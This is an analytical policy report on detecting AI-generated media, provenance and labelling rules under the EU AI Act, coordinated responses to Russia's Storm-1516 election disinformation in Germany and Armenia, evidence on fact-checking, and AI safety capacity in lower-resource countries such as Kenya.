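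The researchers trained AASIST, an established detector, on an earlier English and Chinese benchmark. Its accuracy was 94.08% on that benchmark and 70.65% on SEA-CF. They also report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes the detector misses equals the percentage of genuine files it wrongly flags. The last column of the table shows the result of putting that rate into the formula above, again with 2% fakes.

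| Detector and training | Equal error rate, English and Chinese | Equal error rate, SEA-CF | Correct flags on SEA-CF languages if 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, English and Chinese only | 6.76% | 28.13% | 5% |
| AASIST, with the six languages added | 8.16% | 15.74% | 10% |
| GARUDA, with a quarter of the combined data | 6.19% | 8.29% | 18% |
| GARUDA, with all the combined data | 1.68% | 2.78% | 42% |

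GARUDA is the researchers' own detector, shown here in its best version. It has fewer than a billion parameters and takes 1.21 seconds to produce a result, compared with 12.32 seconds for a larger model they also trained. Its equal error rate rose only to 3.17% on fakes from codecs absent from the training data. The results with a quarter of the data are the most encouraging for lower-resource countries, because they suggest that a useful detector needs some local speech but perhaps not a very large collection.

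Without special training, five general-purpose audio models reached only 4% to 8% accuracy on SEA-CF. The test's design implies ten fakes for every genuine recording, so a model that always answered "real" would score about 9%, and one that always answered "fake" would score about 91%. The equal error rates are therefore a better guide than the accuracy figures.

Phukan and colleagues attribute AASIST's sharp drop in performance to differences in sounds, tones and rhythm. That is plausible, but the recordings changed too. The earlier benchmark used two standard English and Chinese speech collections, while SEA-CF includes volunteers' recordings and YouTube audio. The paper reports no separate score for each language, so a Thai newsroom cannot tell whether detection works better or worse in Thai than on average. SEA-CF leaves out Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tagalog. Its fakes are clean rebuilt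 recordings, so noisy scam calls would probably be harder to detect.

### Classifiers that judge the claim

Some software predicts whether a claim is false, regardless of who or what wrote it. *PolyTruth* (Gouliev, Wang and Waters, 2025) compared five such classifiers in more than 25 languages. One motive was Facebook's failure to filter harmful posts in Myanmar, where its systems had too little training data in the local language. The study paired each of 30,243 claims that European fact-checkers had debunked between 2009 and 2024 with a true statement on the same subject. It measured F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims caught, and has a maximum of 1.

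The best classifier, RemBERT, scored 0.91 on languages with plenty of examples and 0.78 on those with few. The weakest, mBERT, fell from 0.83 to 0.61, and the other three dropped by 0.15 to 0.18. Training took from one hour on a single high-end chip to about three hours on two. A university in a lower-resource country could rent that much computing cheaply, so fact-checked claims in its languages are the scarcer resource.

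The gap is probably larger for the languages that most concern lower-resource countries. The low-resource average came from languages such as Bulgarian, Greek, Hungarian and Slovak, which have few entries in this collection but a lot of text online, so Hausa or Tigrinya would be a much harder test. (Elsewhere the paper counts Hungarian as high-resource.)

The scores are also likely to be too high. Gouliev and colleagues produced most of the true statements with OpenAI's software, so a classifier may have learned to separate machine-written corrections from human-written rumours. Half of the test statements were false, a far larger share than in an ordinary news feed. The classifiers also judged each statement without looking anything up, and they made mistakes on satire, wrong population figures and Romanian claims about COVID-19 that required medical knowledge.

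### How South Africans judged AI-written news

People who know a country might notice mistakes that software misses. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) tested this with 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*. They chose ten genuine English-language articles from South African outlets and had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write a false version of each. In one, the model invented insiders who attributed a police commissioner's accusations against senior officials to a personal vendetta. Every participant rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

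South Africans' ratings of true articles were 40% off the ideal, compared with 52% for other participants. Their ratings of fake articles were 62% off, compared with 55% for the others. The researchers conclude that South Africans recognised true news better but were worse at spotting fakes, perhaps because they trust news more.

Turning those distances back into average ratings gives a bleaker result:

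| Group | True articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both the South Africans and the other participants found the fake articles slightly more believable than the real ones. South Africans gave higher ratings to both kinds, which made them appear better at judging true news and worse at judging fake news. Their familiarity with the country did not help them tell the two apart. They said they relied more on what they knew about the subject, while the other participants relied more on grammar and structure. Grammar is a poor clue because current models seldom make mistakes in English.

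The sample was small, so the differences between the groups may be due to chance, and more than two thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24. All the articles were in English, so the study does not show how readers would judge news in isiZulu or Sesotho, which a model may write less naturally. It still suggests that a fact-checking team cannot rely on readers to report convincing AI-written articles.

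### Judging detectors by their usefulness

A detector's equal error rate doesn't show whether a journalist in Accra can run it on an old laptop. WITNESS therefore proposes six criteria for judging detectors, each with a checklist of questions. The criteria draw on interviews and on cases that fact-checkers sent to WITNESS's expert help line between March 2023 and April 2025, as anlen and Wojciak describe.

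| Criterion | What to ask | What went wrong in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions | Does it work on compressed, noisy or unusual files? | Detectors could not settle a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's war because radio sound differed from their training data |
| Clear results | Does it explain its findings and limits? | Fact-checkers struggled to interpret bare confidence scores |
| Access | Can the intended users afford and operate it? | A voice tool required Python programming |
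| Fairness | Does it work for all languages, accents and skin tones? | Dark skin and heavy compression hindered analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician |
| Durability | Does someone update it, and withdraw it once it is out of date? | Fact-checkers who found a tool useless did not go back to it |
| Fit with other checks | Does it add to witnesses, image searches and context? | A detector wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president, and human experts caught the error |

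These cases show how detectors fail but not how often, since people tend to ask for help with the hardest files. The criteria also set no pass marks, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same tool. A buyer could combine the criteria with error rates for each language the vendor says the tool covers, which would expose a detector that does well on average but is useless in Hausa.

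As with jailbreak methods, publishing every detail of a detector would help the people it is meant to stop, so anlen and Wojciak recommend describing its purpose and training data only in general terms.

In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025), anlen argues that the many commentators who were relieved that AI had not swung the 2024 elections overlooked the experience of journalists and human rights defenders outside rich countries. WITNESS (2025) has asked NIST, the US standards agency, to build the criteria into its detection standards. In March 2026, WITNESS staff also published a detection benchmark with researchers from Microsoft and Northwestern University (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*).

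### Common standards

Fact-checkers should be able to read every company's labels with the same program. After its 2024 workshop, the ITU set up a forum on multimedia authenticity standards with the two other main international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, according to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*. Participants listed by IEC, ISO and ITU include C2PA, WITNESS and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. This mix supports the earlier judgement by Bucknall's team that rivals can develop provenance and watermarking methods together at fairly low risk.

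The forum published its first two papers, one technical and one on policy, in July 2025, according to ITU (2025). The technical paper sorts existing standards into five groups: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. It has no group for detection, although the ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* include deepfake detection. That gap matters for lower-resource countries, where many files will arrive without a label or a watermark. The forum's stated tasks are to map standards and find gaps, so other bodies will have to write and adopt the missing standards.

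### The EU's labelling duty

The European Union has gone further and made labelling a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That period is now over, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes, so the duty covers both old and new systems.

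Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes and label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The disclosure duty does not cover individuals acting privately, and covert propagandists will ignore it.

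The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* suggests how to comply with the law. It is voluntary, and 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are not on the list, though the law still applies to companies that offer their systems in the EU.

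Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the main commitments:

- **Marking:** usually at least two layers, in practice signed data and a watermark.
- **Text:** a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens.
- **Checking:** a detector for the company's own marks, with free and unlimited access for fact-checkers, media, researchers and civil society groups.
- **Connecting the detectors:** by 2 February 2027, some way to check a file without trying every company's detector in turn.

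The code's promise of free access could help a small fact-checking team more than anything else in it, because watermark checks produce so few false alarms. But the code supports a European law, so a team in Nairobi will depend on companies giving it the same access. The 200-token threshold also amounts to less text in some languages than in others, since models often need several times as many tokens for a sentence in Tamil as for the same sentence in English.

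IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, points out that no current technique meets all four of the law's requirements for marking, which must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. It reads the code's demand for signed data as effectively a demand for C2PA. The code is weaker for open-weight models. Its final version softened the requirements for marks inside the model itself, and PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, describes these marks as recommended. A user who downloads a model may therefore be able to remove the only marks it produces. Developers of closed systems are moving faster. By August, Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

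### Old phones and anonymous witnesses

Provenance data works best when nearly every file has it, but near-universal adoption would do the most harm to people without it. Once viewers expect a signed record, a genuine video from an old phone looks suspicious. A police force accused of a beating could point to the missing record and call the video a fake. Politicians already call real videos fake without relying on missing records. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, and experts who were sure it was authentic found this hard to demonstrate. anlen and Wojciak think digital divides rule out universal provenance standards, which is one reason they consider detectors indispensable.

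A signed record can also endanger the person who made it. C2PA does not require a name, but a time, a place or a device's certificate may be enough for a security service to find a witness. IPTC reports that under the EU's code, signatories are to leave private information out of their marks unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

The EU avoids much of the burden by placing its duties on AI companies and professional users. A person who films a protest with an ordinary camera app does not have to prove anything. But a truthful video may still carry an AI mark if someone used AI to hide witnesses' faces or disguise a voice. The code offers a separate icon for modified content. Freshfields reports that people in several EU countries noticed and understood icons better with a word such as "modified" on them. Governments elsewhere should repeat those tests in their own languages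 before copying the icons.

A newsroom or human rights group could also check an original recording, remove identifying details and sign the published copy in its own name. Viewers then have to trust the organisation, and in some countries no organisation can do this safely. Platforms can reduce the harm by never treating a missing record as a warning sign.

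## Responding together to a disinformation campaign

In the week before Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025, videos on social media appeared to show officials cheating the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). In one, someone opened postal votes and shredded ballots. Another claimed that ballots in Leipzig left out an AfD candidate. The German security services blamed Storm-1516, a Russian operation that puts staged and AI-altered videos on fake news sites and spreads them through influencers. Several groups shared the work of responding, most of them under different governments or employers.

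| Step | Who did it in the German case | When |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Journalists and researchers found the network; election offices picked up the ballot videos | From late 2024; the week of 17 February 2025 |
| Preserving evidence | Researchers monitoring the election | Throughout the campaign |
| Verifying | Election offices in Hamburg and Leipzig | Hamburg replied on 20 February |
| Attributing | Interior ministry, later the whole federal government | 21 February, then formally on 12 December |
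| Warning partners | A group of ten monitoring organisations | As incidents happened |
| Asking platforms to act | The same group | During the campaign, with uneven results |
| Informing the public | Election offices, the ministry and the press | 20 and 21 February |
| Reviewing | The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, and partners | July 2025 |

### Noticing and saving the evidence

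When the ballot videos appeared, analysts could compare them with Storm-1516's known pattern. Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari credit the newsroom Correctiv, the ratings company NewsGuard and the Gnida Project, an informal collective that tracks Russian disinformation, with documenting how the operation turned to Germany after the governing coalition collapsed in late 2024. The operation soon registered more than a hundred fake news sites with German names.

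Evidence can disappear quickly, sometimes because a platform removes it after a report. An influencer who shared Storm-1516 videos lost an account after researchers reported it. By then the researchers had recorded that the videos gained about 1,000 views for every hour online, according to ISD's *Assessment of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2025). Real audiences watch less at night, so such a steady rate suggests automated viewing, which a single screenshot would not have shown. Investigators therefore need to save the file, its address and the account details, and record the view count at regular intervals, before they ask a platform to delete anything.

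### Verifying and attributing

The Journal reports that Hamburg's election office issued its rebuttal on 20 February, the same day one copy of the shredding video appeared on Facebook. Officials pointed out features that real ballots did not have. According to International IDEA, Leipzig's officials explained that they had printed all the ballots in one production run, which ruled out the supposed error. Neither city needed an AI detector, which could have cleared genuine footage of forged ballots. An official who knows what a ballot looks like could expose the forgery in minutes.

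Identifying the culprit is harder. On 21 February, two days before the vote, the interior ministry said the security services had assessed the videos as Storm-1516's work. It pointed to a similar video of ballots being destroyed in the 2024 American election, which US agencies had publicly called a Russian influence operation (The Record's *German election targeted by Russian disinformation, security services warn*). The German warning came quickly partly because the US agencies had already attributed the American video in October 2024, about a day after it spread.

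Germany waited almost ten months to accuse Russia formally. On 12 December 2025 it said it could "state definitively" that Russia had tried to influence the election through Storm-1516, according to Euronews (2025). Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that Germany summoned the Russian ambassador and promised countermeasures with European partners. The Russian embassy rejected the accusation, according to DW.

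The two statements served different purposes. A warning to voters must come before they vote and can rest on a probable link. Sanctions or a diplomatic protest need stronger evidence, since a mistake would discredit later accusations. A government that treats a provisional finding as certain runs the same risk, so it should say how confident it is.

Even a thorough investigation may not confirm who ran a disinformation campaign. The Washington Post named a suspected officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as Storm-1516's financier and coordinator. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, corroborated the links but could not confirm the officer's direct involvement, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026).

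Inconsistent names for operations also cause trouble. *Russian disinformation targets voting system and candidates in German elections* (Flannery, 2026) treats "Matryoshka", "Operation Overload" and "Storm-1516" as one operation, while ISD describes Overload and Storm-1516 separately. VIGINUM and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, have agreed on a common unit called the information manipulation set. It groups the tools, accounts and habits that seem to come from one source, even if that source is still unknown. Analysts in two countries can then compare findings without first agreeing on who is responsible.

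### Warning partners and asking platforms to act

Ten organisations monitored the German election with 16 German partners and alerted the relevant people as incidents happened, according to Alliance4Europe's *Foreign Information Manipulation in the 2025 German Federal Election*. Such warnings matter because operations reuse their online infrastructure. In June 2026, *Noise Without Effect* (Marinier and Châtelet, 2026) identified 56 Storm-1516 sites aimed at Armenia and 17 aimed at France's municipal elections, all on the same infrastructure. A French investigator who shares a list of domains can therefore help a colleague in Yerevan find later sites.

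ISD concluded, from fairly limited data, that mainstream platforms failed to act on content that monitors had flagged, and that the smaller network Bluesky was more proactive. X removed a new account of the sanctioned Russian broadcaster RT, restored it, then removed it again about a day later. Outside researchers could not see who made these decisions or why.

### Telling the public without spreading the fake

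A public response can spread a falsehood to more people than it would otherwise have reached. Russian pranksters posing as Ukrainian officials called the conservative politician Johann Wadephul and twisted his words to suggest that his party would break its campaign promises. After Wadephul addressed the prank publicly, the German press covered it and it reached a broad audience. The case for a public response to the shredding videos was stronger, because they were already spreading and could have persuaded AfD supporters that the result was rigged.

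Journalists also helped a campaign by reporting too soon. In December 2024 vandals filled the exhaust pipes of cars with foam and left stickers promoting the Green candidate, Robert Habeck. Bild, one of Germany's largest newspapers, blamed climate activists. Other outlets repeated the story, which went unchallenged for several days. German intelligence later concluded that Russia had most likely hired the vandals. The deception involved no AI and very little social media.

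A campaign's reach should guide how prominently officials respond, but reach figures are unreliable. Over about three months, Storm-1516 and a related foundation published 12 fabricated German stories or videos. According to platform figures, posts promoting them received at least 25 million views and about 9,750 interactions. If both figures cover the same posts, that is about one interaction for every 2,600 views, which suggests that many viewers were inattentive or did not exist. An interior ministry spokesman said the ballot campaign had not reached many people.

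### Reviewing, and the same trick again

ISD's review appeared about five months after the vote. It puts total views for all the foreign operations it observed at 55,138,318. That figure is far more exact than the evidence allows, because it includes estimates from samples and the view counts shown on the posts were inflated. Some of the reviewers had also run the response, so an outside assessor would have been a useful check on what they thought had worked.

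The same kind of video returned in September 2026, when Saxony-Anhalt voted. One clip, on X by 4 September, showed someone crossing out AfD postal votes. DW found that all three ballots carried the same name and lacked the punched hole that lets blind voters use a template. Rzeczpospolita's *Nagrania z niszczeniem głosów na AfD w sieci* dates the check to the night after the vote. DW's check came at least two days after the clip appeared, whereas Hamburg's election office had responded within hours in 2025.

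The video had only about 10,000 views on X, which can't explain the AfD's rise to 43.8% of the vote, more than double its previous share. The weekly Die Zeit added to the suspicion by mistakenly reporting that officials in Halle had begun counting postal votes before the polls closed, and posts alleging fraud kept citing the report, according to RTVE's *Elecciones en Sajonia-Anhalt* (2026). Die Zeit published a correction explaining its error.

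Mecklenburg-Vorpommern voted later that month, and videos claimed that its ballots omitted the AfD. One post on X had more than three million views. According to Klein's *Videos mit gefälschten Stimmzetteln ohne AfD gehen viral*, the state election office could reply that sample ballots were on its website and that voters had had the real ones since August. A detector also put the probability that the voices were AI-generated above 99%. The sample ballots were better evidence against the claim, because a true complaint can also have an AI voiceover. Any election office can publish sample ballots in advance at almost no cost.

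### Armenia asks for help in advance

Armenia prepared differently for the same operation. On 13 February 2026, 114 days before its parliamentary election, it asked the EU for a rapid response team, according to *EU eyes mission to "shield Armenia vote"* (2026). The EU had sent about 20 people to Moldova for its 2025 election. The EU's foreign policy chief announced the Armenian deployment on 16 March, according to Zartonk Media's *European Union to Deploy Hybrid Rapid Response Team to Armenia* (2026). Eight EU states also sent cybersecurity specialists, who finished on 10 June, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment* (2026).

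Nobody knows how much this contributed to the outcome. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the campaign's main target, won re-election on 7 June, but he had also led the polls beforehand. Marinier and Châtelet published their review three days after the vote. It used data on what TikTok, YouTube and Bluesky showed logged-out users in Paris, so it provides little evidence of what Armenians saw.

DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) was slower but better designed. It compared nine mainstream and nine pro-Russian outlets over the first five months of 2026 and the same months of 2025, which helps separate the campaign from the outlets' usual coverage. It appeared eleven weeks after the election, too late to help voters but early enough to help the next country targeted.

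### The standing arrangements in late 2026

In 2025 the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism began using a Collective Response Framework, whose development the EEAS had led, and monitored foreign interference in Moldova's election. It issued three collective statements that year, on covert Russian influence, Hong Kong's arrest warrants and Iran's repression of people abroad, according to the EEAS (2026) report on its own activities. A joint statement shows a foreign government that its target has allies, but it comes too late to correct a false video released days before a vote.

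The EU's Rapid Alert System connects analysts in the member states, and a separate body, FIMI-ISAC, connects civil society groups. The latest annual threat report from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), covers 540 incidents in 2025 involving about 10,500 channels. The EEAS recorded each incident in STIX, a standard format for sharing data on cyber threats. Ukraine was the target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71. The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, though it saw signs that these were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks.

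The EEAS recorded 147 incidents involving AI, or 27% of the total, up from 41 in 2024. It warns that its sample of operations is selective and does not represent all such activity. For instance, 88% of the recorded items came from X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from other platforms.

The report also proposes a "Deterrence Playbook", which would use sanctions, police work and platform regulation against the companies and intermediaries that keep operations running. Targeting them is sensible because a web host has more to lose than someone running an anonymous account. But Storm-1516 was still active in Germany six months later, so the approach has not yet been shown to work.

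WITNESS's expert help line, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, has forensic specialists examine individual audio, image or video files that fact-checkers and journalists find suspicious. It gives small newsrooms skills they could not afford, and its experts caught the detector's error over the Ghanaian president's recording. WITNESS's detailed account of the Force's cases ends in April 2025, so its current speed and workload are hard to judge. The Force also can't help much with campaigns like the German one, which used a forged piece of paper.

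Networks of fact-checkers spread findings across languages. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE was using DW's work on Saxony-Anhalt within a day, by 7 September. The International Fact-Checking Network certifies members that meet its code of principles, but an audience member at a 2025 UN meeting observed that none of them works from Russia or China (Digital Watch's *Open Forum #52 Strengthening Information Integrity Through Coalitions* (2025)). The EEAS also reports that a new Russia-linked group, the Global Fact-Checking Network, is active in Africa. Because such imitations exist, a newsroom should check who vets a fact-checker before reusing its findings.

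The UN Development Programme (UNDP) founded its Global Action Coalition on Information Integrity and Elections in 2022. Since 2024 it has supported national coalitions of election authorities, media, platforms and civil society. By mid-2025 it was planning new German-funded coalitions whose work would extend beyond elections. UNDP credits the coalitions with quicker and more consistent responses, but this is its own assessment. The design suits lower-resource countries because members agree on who will contact whom before an emergency. It also carries a risk where a government that spreads false claims is a member.

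### What the United States closed

The American agencies whose 2024 finding had helped Germany were shrinking as the German videos spread. In early February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had exposed foreign propaganda and funded work against it abroad. That summer the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to its Foreign Malign Influence Center.

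The United States then withdrew from joint work. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the State Department had ended agreements on countering foreign disinformation with about 22 European and African countries. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, the Freedom Online Coalition and International IDEA, which advises on elections. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

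The administration says these offices threatened Americans' free speech. The complaint has some basis, since the Global Engagement Center had given a grant to a British group that also rated American news sites for disinformation risk, and conservative outlets did badly. A ban on funding work about domestic media would have dealt with that problem, but closing the offices also ended their undisputed work on foreign operations.

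The effect on partners is hard to measure. Germany and France have their own services and can investigate without American help, though perhaps more slowly. Smaller countries that relied on an American assessment, or on an American grant to a local fact-checker, have fewer alternatives. A German official said in 2025 that DW Akademie, Deutsche Welle's training arm, had become particularly important after the US aid agency stopped supporting media abroad. The G7 mechanism still issued joint statements in August and September 2025, so cooperation with Washington has not stopped altogether.

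### Do fact-checks, warnings and takedowns work?

*The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, 2021) reports on simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a fact-check reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing only the false claim raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points. The results varied surprisingly little between countries, which is encouraging for places where such research is rare.

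Warning labels also help, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Across 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that fact-checkers' labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

These experiments measure how a correction affects people who see it, but many people never do. Suppose that half of a post's remaining views arrive every six hours. A label added after two hours would cover about 79% of all views and, using Martel and Rand's figure, reduce belief across the whole audience by roughly 22%. A label added after a day would cover 6% of views and reduce belief by less than 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Hamburg's same-day answer was more useful than a better-researched one after the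 election.

Correcting a false belief may not change how someone votes. In a French experiment before the 2017 presidential election, Oscar Barrera and colleagues found that fact-checks of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen improved people's knowledge but did not reduce support for her. Corrections may be more useful against false claims of election fraud, because the belief itself does the damage. In *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility* (2025), John Carey and colleagues found that people in the United States and Brazil trusted elections more after reading in advance how officials keep them secure, or after reading corrections from credible sources.

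The evidence on takedowns is mixed. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that less misinformation circulated on Twitter after it removed about 70,000 accounts following the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, including among users who had followed the banned accounts. But when Facebook deleted anti-vaccine pages during the pandemic, David Broniatowski and colleagues (2023) found no lasting fall in overall engagement with such content, because people found it elsewhere on the site. Operations like Storm-1516 can register a hundred sites in a few weeks, so takedowns probably delay them more than stop them.

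### Private messages

WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so it cannot read them to label or remove false ones, but it can limit how they spread. In 2020 it stopped users from forwarding much-forwarded messages to more than one chat at a time, and by its own count the number of such messages fell by 70%. That count includes true messages as well as false ones.

Corrections can also reach people through the same app if recipients trust the sender. In Zimbabwe, Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelby Liu (2020) tested WhatsApp messages about COVID-19 from a local civil society organisation to its subscribers. The messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations and reduced harmful behaviour, such as breaking lockdown rules, by 30 percentage points. The subscribers had chosen to hear from the organisation, so a stranger's message would probably have less effect.

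Reducing exposure to disinformation may not be enough. Before Brazil's 2022 election, Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid people to stop opening images, audio and video on WhatsApp for three weeks. Participants remembered seeing fewer false rumours, but were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Who decides what is false

Some governments want false content defined and removed because a rumour can start a riot within hours, long before a court could rule on it. Singapore's 2019 law therefore lets ministers order a correction or a removal when a false statement of fact harms the public interest, with an appeal to the courts afterwards. Ministers can act quickly under this law, but they can also rule on claims about their own government.

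Elsewhere, governments have used such laws against critics. Since March 2022 Russia has threatened up to 15 years in prison for "false information" about its armed forces, which in practice includes accurate descriptions of the war in Ukraine. Turkey introduced prison terms of up to three years for spreading false information that same year, and press freedom groups objected that the wording could cover ordinary reporting. If a treaty required every state to remove false content, such governments could cite it to justify these laws.

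The opposite position is that democracies should mostly leave disinformation alone. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election over Russian interference. Vice President JD Vance replied that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy a democracy, it "wasn't very strong to begin with". His argument has some force, because researchers find that disinformation has weak effects in elections, and cancelling a vote does more visible harm than most fakes. But it does not apply to Hamburg's response, in which the election office published facts that anyone could check and did not delete anything or punish anyone.

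Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026), a UN University brief, that when officials cannot see how a platform spreads material, they often turn to cruder tools they can control, such as vague "fake news" laws, emergency takedowns and internet shutdowns. He thinks a UN regime for policing truth is neither desirable nor realistic. He argues that better access to data would protect free speech as well as help investigators.

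European bodies try to act against deceptive behaviour rather than judge opinions. The EEAS defines foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. A fake BBC report or a network of invented citizens fits this definition whatever it argues, but a pensioner's sincere opposition to sanctions does not.

This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. The EEAS classes 86% of the roughly 3,000 channels it mapped as "state-aligned", which means it has not tied them to a government. Its activity report also lists "EU accession leads to loss of sovereignty" among disinformation messages, though this is a contestable opinion that people argue about honestly in accession debates. The networks that push it may well be fake, but the report should condemn the fake accounts, not the opinion.

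In another hard case, GlobalHye, an Armenian diaspora group in the United States, openly campaigned against Pashinyan, as it was entitled to do, but also reposted a video that fact-checkers had linked to Storm-1516. The sensible response is to correct the video and leave the group free to campaign. Some deception is also domestic, and bodies that deal only with foreign interference cannot address it. Before the German election, for example, Democracy Reporting International found 138 undeclared political accounts on TikTok, 69% of which impersonated AfD politicians or posed as official party pages.

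The EU does not always follow its own principle. Its 2022 ban on RT applies to everything the broadcaster publishes, true or false. The European Federation of Journalists objected to the ban, but an EU court upheld it. Enforcement is also incomplete. ISD found that 17 of 31 sites copying RT's German service were reachable through Germany's largest internet providers. The three most popular each drew more than 100,000 visitors in December 2024.

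Independent verification and published reasons would make any of these measures easier to trust. Governments should publish as much of the technical evidence for an attribution as they safely can, so that outside researchers can check it. A platform that removes a post should tell its author why, as EU law already requires. If a state requested the removal, the public should know. Chesterman wants the UN human rights office to issue guidance on disclosing such requests and on the limits international law places on emergency powers and shutdowns.

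Chesterman's main proposal is a model protocol that would let vetted researchers see advertising records, recommendation results and signs of coordinated fake accounts. It would include privacy safeguards and an independent review when a platform refuses. He suggests three pilots within five years, covering elections, health and climate. Platforms will resist by citing privacy and trade secrets, as they have under the EU's similar rules, and some governments will not want researchers examining their propaganda. He proposes that UNESCO lead the work, so it would begin without the United States, where most of the platforms have their headquarters.

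## Giving lower-resource countries the means to take part

Hamburg's election office could respond to a false video within hours because it employed people who knew what the ballots looked like. Testing models, checking recordings and writing assessments also take staff, and usually computers, data and long-term funding. A lower-resource country may be short of all of these. Much of the help offered so far consists of courses and computing time for start-ups, which do little to help someone test a model in Kiswahili.

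### Africa's starting point

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) provides the usual baseline for African countries' work on AI safety. It uses the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, for which researchers in each country looked for laws, government action and civil society work. Of the 41 African countries assessed, 11 showed some activity on safety, accuracy and reliability, and only Kenya showed it in all three categories.

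Countries did not have to do much to count as active. Kenya's entry under government frameworks, for example, was a passage in its Digital Masterplan calling for more research and a future national AI plan. The evidence also ends in November 2023, a year before Kenya joined the Network.

A second edition appeared in July 2026, with evidence up to September 2025. The 39 African countries in it averaged 22 out of 100, compared with 35 worldwide, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Kenya came third in Africa with 39.5, behind Nigeria and Egypt. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria had recently adopted new AI safety measures. These five can't be added to the earlier 11, because Morocco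 already had safety work under way and the Center changed its framework between editions.

Neither edition measures whether a country can test a model. Norway, which has the highest score in the world, does not belong to the Network, while the United States, where most frontier developers are based, scores 53.

### Kenya, a member without an institute

Kenya joined the Network at its founding meeting in November 2024, represented by Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology (Mabonga, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). Kenya had no AI safety institute then and does not seem to have created one since. Even so, by July 2025 Kenyans had written fraud tasks for the third joint exercise and graded its Kiswahili answers, so a country can evidently do useful work before it has dedicated premises or funding.

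Kenya has created or proposed several other AI bodies. In June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries, and a draft policy would add a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat and technical working groups, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. A bill would also create an AI Commissioner (EY, 2026). Since December 2025, Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology has had a centre that serves as the national AI hub and focuses on training, research and policy (JKUAT, 2026).

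Testing models is not the main job of any of these bodies. Kenya needs better coordination, since its AI strategy lists fragmentation as a concern. But a joint exercise needs people who can read a thousand Kiswahili answers and explain why two graders disagreed. A small testing team at JKUAT would probably help Kenya more in the Network than another committee.

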